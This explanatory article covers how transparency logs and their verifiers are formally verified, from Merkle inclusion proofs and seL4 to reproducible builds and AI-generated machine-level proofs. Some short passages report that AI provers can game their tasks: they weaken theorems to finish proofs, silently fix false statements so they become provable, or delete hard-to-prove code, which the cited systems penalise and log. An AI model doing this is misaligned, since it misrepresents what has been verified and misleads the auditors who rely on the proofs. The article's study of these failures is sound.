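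Those proofs cover a mathematical model of a log. A team led by Microsoft Research went further and wrote a Merkle tree library together with its proof. Microsoft's *EverCrypt cryptographic provider offers developers greater security assurances* describes the library as a verified client of the team's cryptographic code, written in F*, a language for writing programs with their proofs. The library can insert 2.7 million entries a second. The F* tutorial *Merkle Trees* gives the security theorem for a small teaching version. The theorem has the same form as above, so the reader can construct a collision from an accepted path for the wrong item.

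The library was a by-product of Project Everest, a much larger effort that started in 2016 and aimed to replace the software behind secure web connections. The team's retrospective, *Project Everest* (2025), reports about 1.3 million lines of F*, which take two hours to check on a server with 24 threads. The project put verified cryptography into Firefox and the Linux kernel, but never finished verifying its code for the opening exchange of a secure connection. A Merkle tree is a far smaller thing to verify, with a specification of a few lines.

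### Treating the hash function as a bijection

Linker's slides also list a simpler assumption for such proofs, though he calls a reduction to collisions the ideal. The assumption is that the hash function is a bijection, so different inputs always have different hashes and every possible hash value has an input. This makes the induction almost trivial, because equal hashes imply equal inputs in every row of the table and there is no collision to extract.

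No real hash function is a bijection, because there are more possible inputs than hash values. If a proof assumes that the hash function is a bijection and also specifies the length of its output, the two assumptions contradict each other, and a proof checker will then accept a proof of anything, including that a log with a changed entry 2 is unchanged. Leaving the length unspecified avoids the contradiction, but SHA-256 still does not satisfy the assumption, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to any log in use.

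A proof that assumes equal hashes imply equal inputs can often be repaired. A proof about inclusion uses this assumption only for the few inputs that the two calculations hash. For each of these, the author can instead write "the inputs are equal, or here is a collision", which gives a stronger theorem. *Logical Relations for Formally Verified Authenticated Data Structures* (2025) proves a theorem of this form for a family of data structures, showing that either the client gets the correct result or a hash collision has occurred.

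Without that repair, a proof doesn't show when the hash function is too weak, so readers need to know what the proof's author assumed. An author can introduce an assumption by adding an axiom, which the proof checker accepts without proof. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) reports that its formal proofs, written for the proof checker Isabelle/HOL, are all finished and add no axioms. The paper also marks each result as machine-checked, partly machine-checked or proved only on paper, and describes the link between its model and its Rust code as partial.

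### Tools that model messages

A proof about `check` covers one program on one computer. It doesn't cover who sends which checkpoint to whom, which is what a split view exploits. Protocol provers such as ProVerif and Tamarin analyze these exchanges. They treat messages as symbolic expressions instead of bytes, so a hash is h(*x*), and h(*x*) equals h(*y*) only when *x* equals *y*. The attacker controls the network and can read, block, replay or replace any message, but can't break the cryptography. The tool looks for a sequence of steps that violates the desired property, with no limit on the number of participants. It may find an attack, prove that none exists in the model, or never finish.

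Merkle trees of unlimited size are hard for automated verification tools to handle, and earlier models treated the log as a list that everyone could trust. In *Automatic verification of transparency protocols*, Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023) first assumed a few facts about the log, such as that an accepted inclusion proof means the entry is present, and used ProVerif to prove the protocol secure from these facts. They then used it to prove separately that a Merkle tree satisfies the assumed facts. They had to extend ProVerif to do this.

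One of Cheval and colleagues' two examples is a system in which several trustees hold shares of a decryption key and use them only after someone has logged the request. The property is that if anyone else learns an honest user's secret, and the user can read and verify the log, she will find the request there. They say that nobody has to trust the log's operator, though the trustees must behave correctly. Each trustee in effect also acts as a witness, because it remembers the last root it accepted, requires a consistency proof for the next one, and signs its current root when asked.

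*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) uses Tamarin to examine what happens without that help. When a browser accepts a false certificate, the evidence should identify everyone responsible and nobody else. In plain Certificate Transparency, it does so only if both the monitor and the logs are honest. A dishonest log can hide the false certificate from the monitor, which then cannot blame anyone.

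Treitz compared two remedies. In the first, browsers send a monitor the certificates they receive, along with the logs' signed promises to include them, so an honest monitor can identify both a dishonest issuer and a dishonest log. Chrome does this with a random sample of certificates from users who opt in. In the second remedy, browsers share only checkpoints. The monitor can still catch a log that presents a split view, but it can't tell whether the issuer did anything wrong, because it never sees the certificate.

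Witnesses for an AI developer's log see only checkpoints. They can expose a split view, in which the log shows different versions to different people, but they can't identify who wrote a false entry, so someone else has to hold the entry and its signature. Outside evaluators who submit test results could give the auditor the log's signed promises to include those results, as Chrome does with certificates.

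Treitz assumed in the model that Merkle proofs are perfect, so the result needs something like the inclusion theorem to justify that assumption.

### What each kind of tool leaves out

Linker, who works on protocol verification, argues that protocol provers are the wrong tool for key transparency, which uses logs to show people the correct encryption keys for their contacts. Symbolic expressions have no order, so a model can't express that one hash is smaller than another, and some key logs sort their entries by hash. Cheval and colleagues didn't need to compare hashes because only the order of arrival matters in their examples. However, the attacker in their model constructs the proofs, which matches the real threat.

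Linker also considers a method in which the programmer writes one ordinary program and a compiler generates both the server that produces the proofs and the client that checks them. The programmer gets a security guarantee without having to prove it, but the guarantee does not extend over time or to combinations of different operations, and the programmer can't choose the format of the proofs. Automatically generated proofs for Merkle trees contain hashes that the client could compute for itself. *Logical Relations for Formally Verified Authenticated Data Structures* describes a hand-optimised version that sends only the neighbouring hashes, as RFC 9162 does.

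Linker proposes writing a reference implementation in a language built for code verification, such as Dafny, and proving every security property about that code. The verification would then cover algorithmic details, including the order of hashes and the handling of malformed proofs. It would not need to model messages, because the theorem covers any input the server might send. This approach suits the auditor's inclusion check better, but she would still want a model with several parties to determine who can detect a split view.

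### Checking a ledger that runs on many machines

Operators often keep a log on several machines so that it survives the loss of one, but those machines can disagree even when nobody cheats. In Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), the open-source platform behind Azure Confidential Ledger, one machine leads and the others copy its entries. An entry becomes final, or committed, once a majority of the machines have it and a later signed Merkle root covering it has also been committed.

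Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, described this procedure in TLA+, a language for specifying systems as states and steps. Two of the properties they checked concern the committed entries:

- At any moment, for any two machines, one machine's committed log is a prefix of the other's.
- At every step, each machine's old committed log is a prefix of its new one.

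The first property keeps the machines from holding conflicting histories, and the second is the append-only property. Howard and colleagues used a model checker, a program that visits every state the system can reach. Since CCF can run forever, they had to limit the number of leadership changes, client requests and membership changes. Within these limits, the checker covered about 100 million states, thousands of times as many as the ordinary tests. This is strong evidence that the properties hold, but it doesn't prove them for runs of any length.

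The specification also had to match existing C++ code, about 2,200 of CCF's roughly 63,000 lines. Howard and colleagues recorded what the program did during tests and used the checker to test whether the specification allowed each recorded sequence. This caught mismatches in both directions, but only in runs the tests produced.

The work uncovered six serious bugs, five of which threatened the correctness of the log. One could make a machine roll back committed entries, which an append-only log must never do. Existing tests had already triggered this bug, but they did not check enough to detect it. The first repair for another bug passed every test, but months later a simulation of the improved specification showed that the repair was unsafe. The team fixed all six bugs before they affected users.

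In CCF, the leader replies before the other machines have copied an entry. If the leader then fails, the entry can become invalid, so software that stores provenance records there should wait for confirmation that an entry is committed before treating it as stored. The TLA+ model covers crashes and lost messages, but it assumes that each machine runs the correct program, which CCF relies on special hardware to ensure.

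*Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a design for audits that keep the audited material private, combines TLA+ with Tamarin. The TLA+ model has a verifier, a prover, an auditor, and an attacker who replays old signatures in the current session. It leaves out the cryptography, so a separate Tamarin model covers the key exchange, the hash chain and an attacker on the network. All the checks succeeded, but someone still has to check that the two models describe the same protocol.

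### The unfinished work on key transparency

Key transparency is harder to verify than a plain log because users need the newest key, and an inclusion proof for an old key does not rule out a newer one. The auditor has the same difficulty when she asks for every training run of the hiring model. Brandt, Filić and Markelon noted in *A Formal Treatment of Key Transparency Systems with Scalability Improvements* that companies were adopting these systems without a complete formal security model, and set out to supply one.

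Linker's group is working on machine-checked proofs for the IETF's draft standard. In July 2025, Linker's *Key Transparency Verification Update* (2025) said progress was slower than hoped, partly because the properties were harder to verify than expected. The work had already exposed small problems in the draft, which the group said had been addressed. By March 2026, according to Linker's *Key Transparency Verification Update* (2026), the group had verified a simplified version of the search for the newest key, for users who query the log in the same state. It had not yet extended the proof to users who query at different times, as an auditor and a customer usually would.

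## How a proof is carried down to the code that runs

The inclusion theorem is about a mathematical function called check, but the auditor runs a file of machine instructions. A programmer read RFC 9162 and wrote source code, which a compiler turned into that file. A mistake at any of these stages could make her computer accept a false entry 2 even though the theorem is true.

### Refinement

To close this gap, engineers prove one result for each stage, showing that the lower layer does only what the layer above allows. The name for this relation is refinement. If beh(*X*) stands for everything that *X* can do, the finished chain is:

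beh(machine code) ⊆ beh(source code) ⊆ beh(algorithm) ⊆ beh(specification)

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. An outcome that the specification rules out therefore can't occur in the machine code. For the inclusion check, the layers look like this:

| Layer | Content | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rule for when to accept an inclusion proof | The rule is not the one the auditor needs |
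| Algorithm | A loop that works up from the leaf, one hash at a time | A hash goes on the wrong side when the log size is not a power of two |
| Source code | The same loop, with memory buffers and 64-bit integers | The program reads past the end of a buffer when the operator sends too few hashes |
| Machine code | Instructions that move bytes between memory and registers | The compiler has dropped a check that the source code contains |

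Refinement proofs usually work by simulation. A proof engineer first defines when a state of the lower layer matches a state of the upper one, for example when the 32 bytes at a certain address equal the algorithm's current hash. The engineer then proves that the two layers match at the start and that, whenever they match and the lower layer takes a step, the upper layer can take zero or more steps that restore the match. By induction they match throughout the run, so any answer the lower layer gives is one the upper layer could have given. The upper layer often takes zero steps, because a single hash in the algorithm corresponds to thousands of machine instructions.

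Some properties, such as termination and secrecy, need a separate proof because refinement may not preserve them. Many definitions of refinement allow a program that hangs, because it never gives a forbidden answer. If a specification lets the logging software choose any 32-byte number to hide an easily guessed entry, a program that always chose its own private signing key would satisfy the specification.

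### seL4 and its assumptions

The classic example of a complete chain is seL4, a microkernel, meaning the small core of an operating system that controls memory and lets programs communicate. An Australian research group finished the first proof in 2009. It covered the C code, and the group later extended the chain in both directions:

- **Security:** the specification prevents programs from changing or reading data without permission.
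- **Functional correctness:** the C code does only what the specification allows. An intermediate design layer splits this proof into two steps.
- **Binary correctness:** the machine code does only what the C code allows.

Automated tools compare the compiled seL4 kernel with its C code. A miscompiled kernel would fail this comparison, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The seL4 project notes that only some configurations of the kernel have all these proofs.

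*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the original verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, for a kernel of about 10,000 lines. Writing the kernel itself had taken about two person-years, according to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) in *Pre-QED*.

The research group also published what the proof takes for granted. The list in Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* includes the following:

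| Part | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 600 handwritten lines are correct |
| Hardware | It works as specified, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines leave the kernel in the right starting state |
| Virtual memory | The team found every condition that the kernel's own memory accesses must meet |
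| Devices that write directly to memory | They are absent or behave properly |
| Information leaks | No secrets escape through channels outside the model, such as timing |
| Logic and tools | The logic is consistent and the proof tools work |

If a developer ran its logging software on seL4, a faulty network card with direct access to memory could overwrite an entry before the software hashed it. This would not contradict the theorem proved about seL4.

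The kernel's history suggests that such lists deserve more attention than the proofs. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every category it had not verified, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and the compiler. These are the project's own findings, but the kernel has been in use for over a decade, and hundreds of tests run after every change.

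### Verified compilers

Many proofs cover only the source code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes proofs that Rust code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, computes what the standards define and never panics (stops on an error). The proofs rely on the Rust compiler to translate that code correctly.

The compiler that translates a verified program into machine code can be wrong. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) started from known bugs in LLVM, the software that generates machine code for Rust and many other languages. An AI agent spent up to four hours on each bug, looking for a valid Rust program that triggered it, and the researchers kept the bugs they could confirm by running such a program. The runtime that a verified program relies on can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes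 a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, a language for programs and proofs. The author found it by running a verified version of zlib, a compression library, on many generated inputs.

One answer is to prove the compiler correct. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France began to develop in the 2000s. Its main theorem has roughly this form:

If CompCert compiles *S* to *C*, and *S* has no undefined behaviour, then beh(*C*) ⊆ beh(*S*).

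Undefined behaviour covers operations for which the C standard sets no requirements, such as reading past the end of an array. If a malformed inclusion proof can trigger it in the verifier, CompCert's theorem doesn't apply. A separate proof about the source code must first rule this out.

Testing supports the theorem. In 2011 the makers of Csmith, a program that generates random C code to expose compiler bugs, reported more than 325 bugs in various compilers. The seL4 project recounts that they spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no case where the development version at the time generated wrong code.

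Carrying proofs down to running code has also taken a lot of work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's correctness proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler. AI has since made such work faster. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel ported the compiler to Lean in six weeks.

### Reproducible builds and compiler backdoors

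A verified compiler protects against mistakes, but the auditor may suspect the developer of publishing one program and compiling another. A reproducible build lets her check. The developer publishes the source code, the exact compiler version and the build instructions, and anyone who follows them gets an identical binary. Ordinary builds rarely achieve this, because compilers and packaging tools insert the current time or folder names, or add files in whatever order the disk returns them. Once engineers remove these differences, the auditor can rebuild the program and compare its hash with that of the developer's binary.

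In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, intruders placed a program on the company's build machine that replaced a source file just before compilation and put the original back afterwards. Anyone who later read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. The company signed the compiled software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A rebuild on a clean machine would have produced a different file.

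Rebuilding does not help if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attacker adds two pieces of code to a compiler:

1. When the compiler recognises the program that checks passwords, it inserts a backdoor that accepts a password of the attacker's choice.
2. When the compiler recognises its own source code, it inserts both pieces into the new compiler.

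The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both pieces from the source, but every compiler built with the corrupted binary is still corrupted. People who rebuild the password program all get the same backdoored file. The Induc virus, which spread in 2009, used a cruder form of this attack. It altered a Delphi compiler library so that newly compiled programs carried the virus.

David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to test the first. Let *s* be the source code of compiler *A*, and suppose that *A* reproduces itself exactly when it compiles *s*. Let *T* be an unrelated compiler, and write *T*(*s*) for the file that *T* produces from *s*. The tester computes:

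*A*<sub>1</sub> = *T*(*s*)

*A*<sub>2</sub> = *A*<sub>1</sub>(*s*)

The bytes of *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A* usually differ, because *T* generates code in its own way. But if *A* is honest, both are correct translations of *s*, so they must produce the same output from the same input, and *A*<sub>2</sub> must be identical to *A*. If *A* has a backdoor that *T* lacks, *A*<sub>2</sub> will not contain the backdoor and will differ from *A*. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation gave a formal proof of the method and applied it to several compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler corrupted for the test.

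The method assumes that *T* does not carry a matching backdoor. A successful comparison shows that *A* corresponds to its source, but it would not detect a backdoor written openly in that source. It would also miss an ordinary bug, because a compiler that always makes the same mistake produces the same wrong binary for everyone.

### Proofs about the binary itself

Another way to remove the compiler from the trusted base is to prove the theorem about the finished binary. The proof then needs a mathematical model of the processor, which defines how each instruction affects registers and memory. The proof covers the instructions in the file regardless of how they got there, so it would also cover a backdoor inserted by Thompson's compiler.

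Whether the proof would expose a backdoor depends on the specification. A password program that also accepted an attacker's password could still satisfy a theorem that it never crashes, but it would violate a theorem that it accepts only the user's password.

Proofs at this level are long and tedious because they have to account for every register and address. AI systems now write most of them, and a proof checker tests the result, although checkers have had bugs too.

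In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, on a model of the RISC-V processor design. The proof covers several processor cores running at once, disk access and power failures. One theorem states that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The work exposed 11 bugs in the kernel. The theorems do not guarantee that the system ever responds, or that one process can't learn another's data.

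*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) addresses a harder kind of program, a small JavaScript engine that generates new machine code while it runs. Its theorem is that the engine, including the code it generates, never crashes, whatever JavaScript program it receives. The theorem alone does not rule out a well-formed write of the wrong data, so a log server with the same guarantee could still write entry 3 over entry 2.

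### What AI-written proofs covered in late 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, and saved the work of writing specifications by starting from existing tests. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, tests open-source libraries by feeding them large numbers of generated inputs. Each library has one or more fuzz harnesses, short programs that pass these inputs to the library.

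In the procedure Lim and colleagues describe, a compiler combines the library and the harness into one RISC-V program, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes. Software then generates the theorem that this program never crashes, and Anthropic's model Claude writes a proof for the proof checker Rocq. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version. To discourage Claude from deleting whatever is hard to prove, the system penalises changes and logs them for audit.

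Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs. It took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A typical binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

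The guarantee has several conditions:

- The input is smaller than 64 MB, a limit that the team can raise by generating a new theorem and proving it again.
- The program runs as a single thread with a fixed memory budget and contains all its libraries in one file.
- The models of the RISC-V processor and of Linux match the real ones.
- The harness and the theorem express what the reader cares about.
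- The Rocq checker works, as do the compiler, operating system and hardware beneath it.

Most people run these libraries on other processors and without the added checks. For them, the result is good evidence about the source code, but the theorem doesn't apply to the file on their computer.

Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls to the library. In their example, a small library reads data in pieces. The harness opens a stream of the input's length, reads from it once and closes it, so the no-crash theorem is true. But the library also allows repeated reads, and a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream gets 16 bytes from beyond the end. In 29 of the libraries with published proofs, the harnesses used 22.1% of the available functions on average. The team built broader harnesses that use 89.3% and allow any legal order of calls,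 but proving theorems about them is harder and remains an open challenge.

The Zellic result, also from October, concerns the x86 processors in most servers and many PCs. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 completed the model and the first proofs about six weeks after starting in mid-September.

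Much of the difficulty comes from glibc, which uses heavily optimised routines chosen to suit the processor. Its routine for comparing text has 316 instructions on the chosen processor, while the one in the simpler library from Anthropic's experiment has 14 on RISC-V. Under the theorem, every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. The theorem does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, but it limits what the program can do before then.

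Leip also lists the main assumptions, which are that the processor matches the one in the team's virtual machine, Linux does not refuse certain requests for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the process. The theorem covers single-threaded programs with their libraries built in. Zellic calls the release a research preview.

In November, Google DeepMind used a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that the proof covers Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. Proving these properties is more ambitious than proving that a program never crashes, because a program that never crashes can still encrypt a message with the wrong key.

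Kohli and Chaudhuri give the proof's length as over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 130 hours to read them, which is manageable but longer than most audits allow for one component. The theorem applies to a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not to all of Signal's library.

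### What the same methods would yield for a log verifier

The auditor's verifier is a good candidate for this kind of proof. It might have about 3,000 lines, it can run as a single thread, and it only has to read some bytes and accept or reject. The value of the proof would depend on which kind of property it established:

| Property | Meaning for the verifier | A bad verifier that would still pass |
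|---|---|---|
| Freedom from crashes | It ends normally on every input | One that accepts everything |
| Functional correctness | It accepts exactly when the specification tells it to | One that follows a flawed specification |
| Security | If it accepts two different entries for the same position, size and root, the proofs yield a hash collision | One that rejects everything |

Anthropic's procedure could also establish the security property, because a harness can contain assertions, which are conditions that stop the program if they are false. The harness would read two entries, two inclusion proofs, a position, a log size and a root from its input. If the verifier accepted both entries and they differed, the harness would run the collide program and assert that it had found two different inputs with the same hash. Random testing would almost never reach that assertion, since a random root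 has about a 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> chance of matching, but a proof covers every input, including the ones that reach it.

The 64 MB limit would hardly matter here, because an inclusion proof has at most 64 hashes, or 2,048 bytes, even for a log of 2<sup>64</sup> entries. A second harness could rule out a verifier that rejects everything by building a tree from the entries in its input and asserting that the verifier accepts every honest proof. The limit would allow that harness only about two million 32-byte entries.

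Both theorems would also hold for a verifier with a broken hash function. If HASH returned zero for every input, any two inputs would collide and the collide program would always succeed. The verifier therefore needs a functional correctness proof that its hash function computes SHA-256. It needs another for the code that checks signatures on checkpoints.

Proofs of this sort are becoming easier to produce. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system verified curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library that Signal uses, in hours. People first had to supply the specifications and a library of trusted facts. Such a proof shows that the code performs the curve's arithmetic correctly, but it does not address the recent doubts about 256-bit curves. Researchers in an Ethereum Foundation project have also used AI provers on Rust code that checks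 Merkle inclusion proofs.

The objection from Lim and colleagues also applies to the auditor's verifier, because the verifier keeps the last checkpoint between calls. If it correctly rejects a checkpoint that rewrites entry 2 but saves that checkpoint anyway, then on the next call it will compare the operator's new checkpoint with the false one and accept it. A harness that makes only one call would miss this bug. The theorem has to cover any sequence of calls, and its proof needs the invariant that the saved checkpoint changes only after a successful consistency check.

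Three earlier projects give a rough idea of the cost:

| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, functional correctness of the C code | About 10,000 | About 200,000 | 20 | About 20 person-years |
| xv6 kernel, binary | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 240 | 102 days |
| SafeJIT, two binaries, freedom from crashes | About 6,500 | 485,000 | 75 | Four weeks |

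A verifier of 3,000 lines would need between 225,000 and 720,000 lines of proof if its ratio of proof to code fell between those of the two binary projects. Judging by the time Ebner needed, an expert with AI agents might produce that in a few weeks. The estimate is crude because a verifier is much simpler than a kernel but must satisfy a stronger property than the one proved for SafeJIT. The expert would spend most of that time on the specification and the structure of the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's instructions to their agents were about three times as long as their paper.

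A log server would be harder to verify because it handles many requests at once and has to keep its entries through disk errors and power cuts. The single-threaded models of Anthropic and Zellic would not fit it. If the auditor only wants to catch alterations, she does not need a proof of the server's correctness, because a correct verifier rejects a bad inclusion proof whatever software produced it. She would want one if she also needed assurance that the server does not lose entries by accident.

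A theorem about the verifier's binary would apply only to that exact file. If the developer recompiled the source with a newer compiler, someone would have to repeat at least part of the proof. With a reproducible build, the auditor can compile the source herself and compare the resulting file's hash with the one in the theorem. If the theorem is about a RISC-V program and her computer has an x86 processor, she can run the program in an emulator, which then becomes part of the trusted computing base. For software on the developer's machines, she would also need evidence from the hardware about which file was loaded.

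## Errors in the specification, the model and the proof checker

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. It doesn't check whether the theorem expresses what the auditor needs, or whether the definitions describe the program she runs. The checker itself may also have a bug. Engineers have made all three kinds of mistake, some of them in software they had described as verified.

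### True theorems that guarantee nothing

Take the append-only property, that the log always begins with everything it contained at any earlier moment. If *L*<sub>t</sub> is the log at time *t*, the specification could read:

for all times *s* ≤ *t*, *L*<sub>s</sub> is the beginning of *L*<sub>t</sub>

A program that ignores every request satisfies this specification, because its log stays empty and the empty list is the beginning of every list. The developer could truthfully advertise the program as an append-only log with a machine-checked proof.

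To repair the specification, its author can tie the log to what the program has told its users. Suppose the program returns a receipt with a position whenever it accepts an entry:

if the program has issued a receipt for entry *e* at position *i* by time *s*, then *L*<sub>t</sub>[*i*] = *e* for all *t* ≥ *s*

A program that issues receipts must now keep the entries, but a program that never issues receipts still passes. The author therefore also has to state when the program must issue a receipt, for example whenever the entry is below a size limit and the disk has room. The author has to think of each useless program in order to add a requirement that excludes it.

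A theorem is also useless if nothing meets its hypothesis. A SHA-256 hash has 32 bytes, which people usually write as 64 characters. If an engineer confuses the two, a theorem about the auditor's verifier might begin "for every root *R* that has 32 bytes and length 64". No such root exists, so the theorem is true of every verifier, including one that accepts everything. More generally, according to *VerusEval* (2026), any program meets a specification if no input can satisfy its condition on inputs or if every output satisfies its condition on outputs. The engineer should delete the length-64 condition and then prove that at least one input meets the remaining conditions, such as the eight-entry log with its root and the inclusion proof for entry 2.

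The order of "every" and "some" causes subtler trouble. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) takes a theorem from calculus, that under certain conditions a function has a point where it is at least as large as everywhere else. With the quantifiers swapped, the statement is that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, because the same point will do. The same slip would ruin a theorem about split views:

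| Statement | During a split view |
|---|---|
| There is some root that every reader sees | False |
| For every reader, there is some root that the reader sees | True |

Specifications that demand too much are less dangerous, because the proof usually fails. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, shows a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so anyone who tried to prove this version would soon notice the mistake.

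A proof can also be correct but cover something other than what readers assume. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and according to Xena, 290 theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so. A developer could likewise publish a proof that covers only its log's hash function next to the words "verified log".

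### How well AI systems write specifications

AI systems now write specifications as well as proofs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem. They also cite an agent whose Lean versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but matched the original meaning only 60.5% of the time.

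Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured one form of this problem in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical arguments and used a language model to write a subtly wrong version of each. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate program tried to prove or refute the translations. If the translation of a wrong step could be proved, the translator had silently corrected the mistake.

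One wrong step was that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51 (the correct value is 45). A system called Kimina translated the step but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so the hypothesis is impossible and the false conclusion becomes provable, as with the root of length 64.

All four systems trained specially for translation made many silent corrections. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, made them most often on the three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made them much less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect the corrections are a side effect of training, which favours statements that can be proved.

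*LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that checks students' proofs, reports the same pattern. Human judges found that the system had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully. In a typical case, a student multiplied matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean would not compile the statement, so the software revised it until it compiled, which removed the student's error. If an AI system translated a log developer's written rules in this way, the formal rules could be right while the programmers kept working from the faulty written ones.

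These tests used mathematical statements, while *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications for programs. AI agents wrote specifications for 581 tasks from the programming contest site Codeforces, using Verus, a tool that verifies Rust code. The researchers then ran each specification on correct and incorrect examples, including inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs.

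| Model | Specifications that accepted all correct examples | Specifications that also rejected all incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6, the best open model | 29.1% | 25.5% |

The gap between the columns comes from specifications that are too weak. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, but the specification accepts any position where the number occurs.

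The models date from early 2026, and newer ones probably score higher. GPT-5.3 Codex could solve 153 of 187 programming tasks for which it had written a wrong specification, so a model that writes good code may still specify it incorrectly. When it reviewed its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 wrong ones. An auditor should therefore not accept a specification just because the AI that wrote it also approved it.

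Testing a specification against wrong answers is a better check. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes programs that passed the verifier even though the conditions on their outputs were wrong. Ordinary tests then exposed the wrong conditions. For the log verifier, the tests should include a false entry 2, a correct entry at the wrong position and an inclusion proof with one hash missing.

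### When the model differs from the program

Many proofs concern a mathematical model of a program, which someone has to write. The SysMoBench benchmark gives AI systems the source code of eleven real systems and has them describe each one in TLA+. It then compares each description, step by step, with recorded runs of the code. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+* reports that leading language models scored nearly 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance to the code and 41% on the properties the description should satisfy.

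The language models tended to reproduce textbooks. When the benchmark's team asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that runs on several machines, it reproduced a specification from the appendix of the paper on Raft, the method Etcd uses to keep those machines in agreement. Claude's description of another system, ZooKeeper, kept every vote a server had received, whereas the real code keeps only the latest vote from each server.

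A similar mistake could spoil a proof about witnesses. If the model keeps every checkpoint a witness has accepted but the real software stores only the latest, a theorem could guarantee that the witness can produce any accepted checkpoint as evidence, even though the real software cannot.

Those scores are for language models on their own. The same team has built an agent, Specula, that gets full marks for conformance and properties on the current tasks. But in one case, the recorded runs never used a particular lock operation, so the benchmark could not assess how the model described it. A review of the benchmark, *SysMoBench* (2026), adds that five of its seven distributed systems solve variants of the same problem, getting machines to agree.

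Tolmach and Klaus prefer to have a fixed program translate the code into the model. If such a translator has a faulty rule, engineers can fix the rule once and the correction applies to every program, while an AI system may make a different mistake each time. For models that can run, Tolmach and Klaus also suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results.

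### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reported 16 bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several machines.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | The server empties its old snapshot file before it has written the new one, so a crash in between loses data |
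| Specification | 2 | A check repeats the condition under which it runs, so it always succeeds |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system can make the tool pass an incorrect program |

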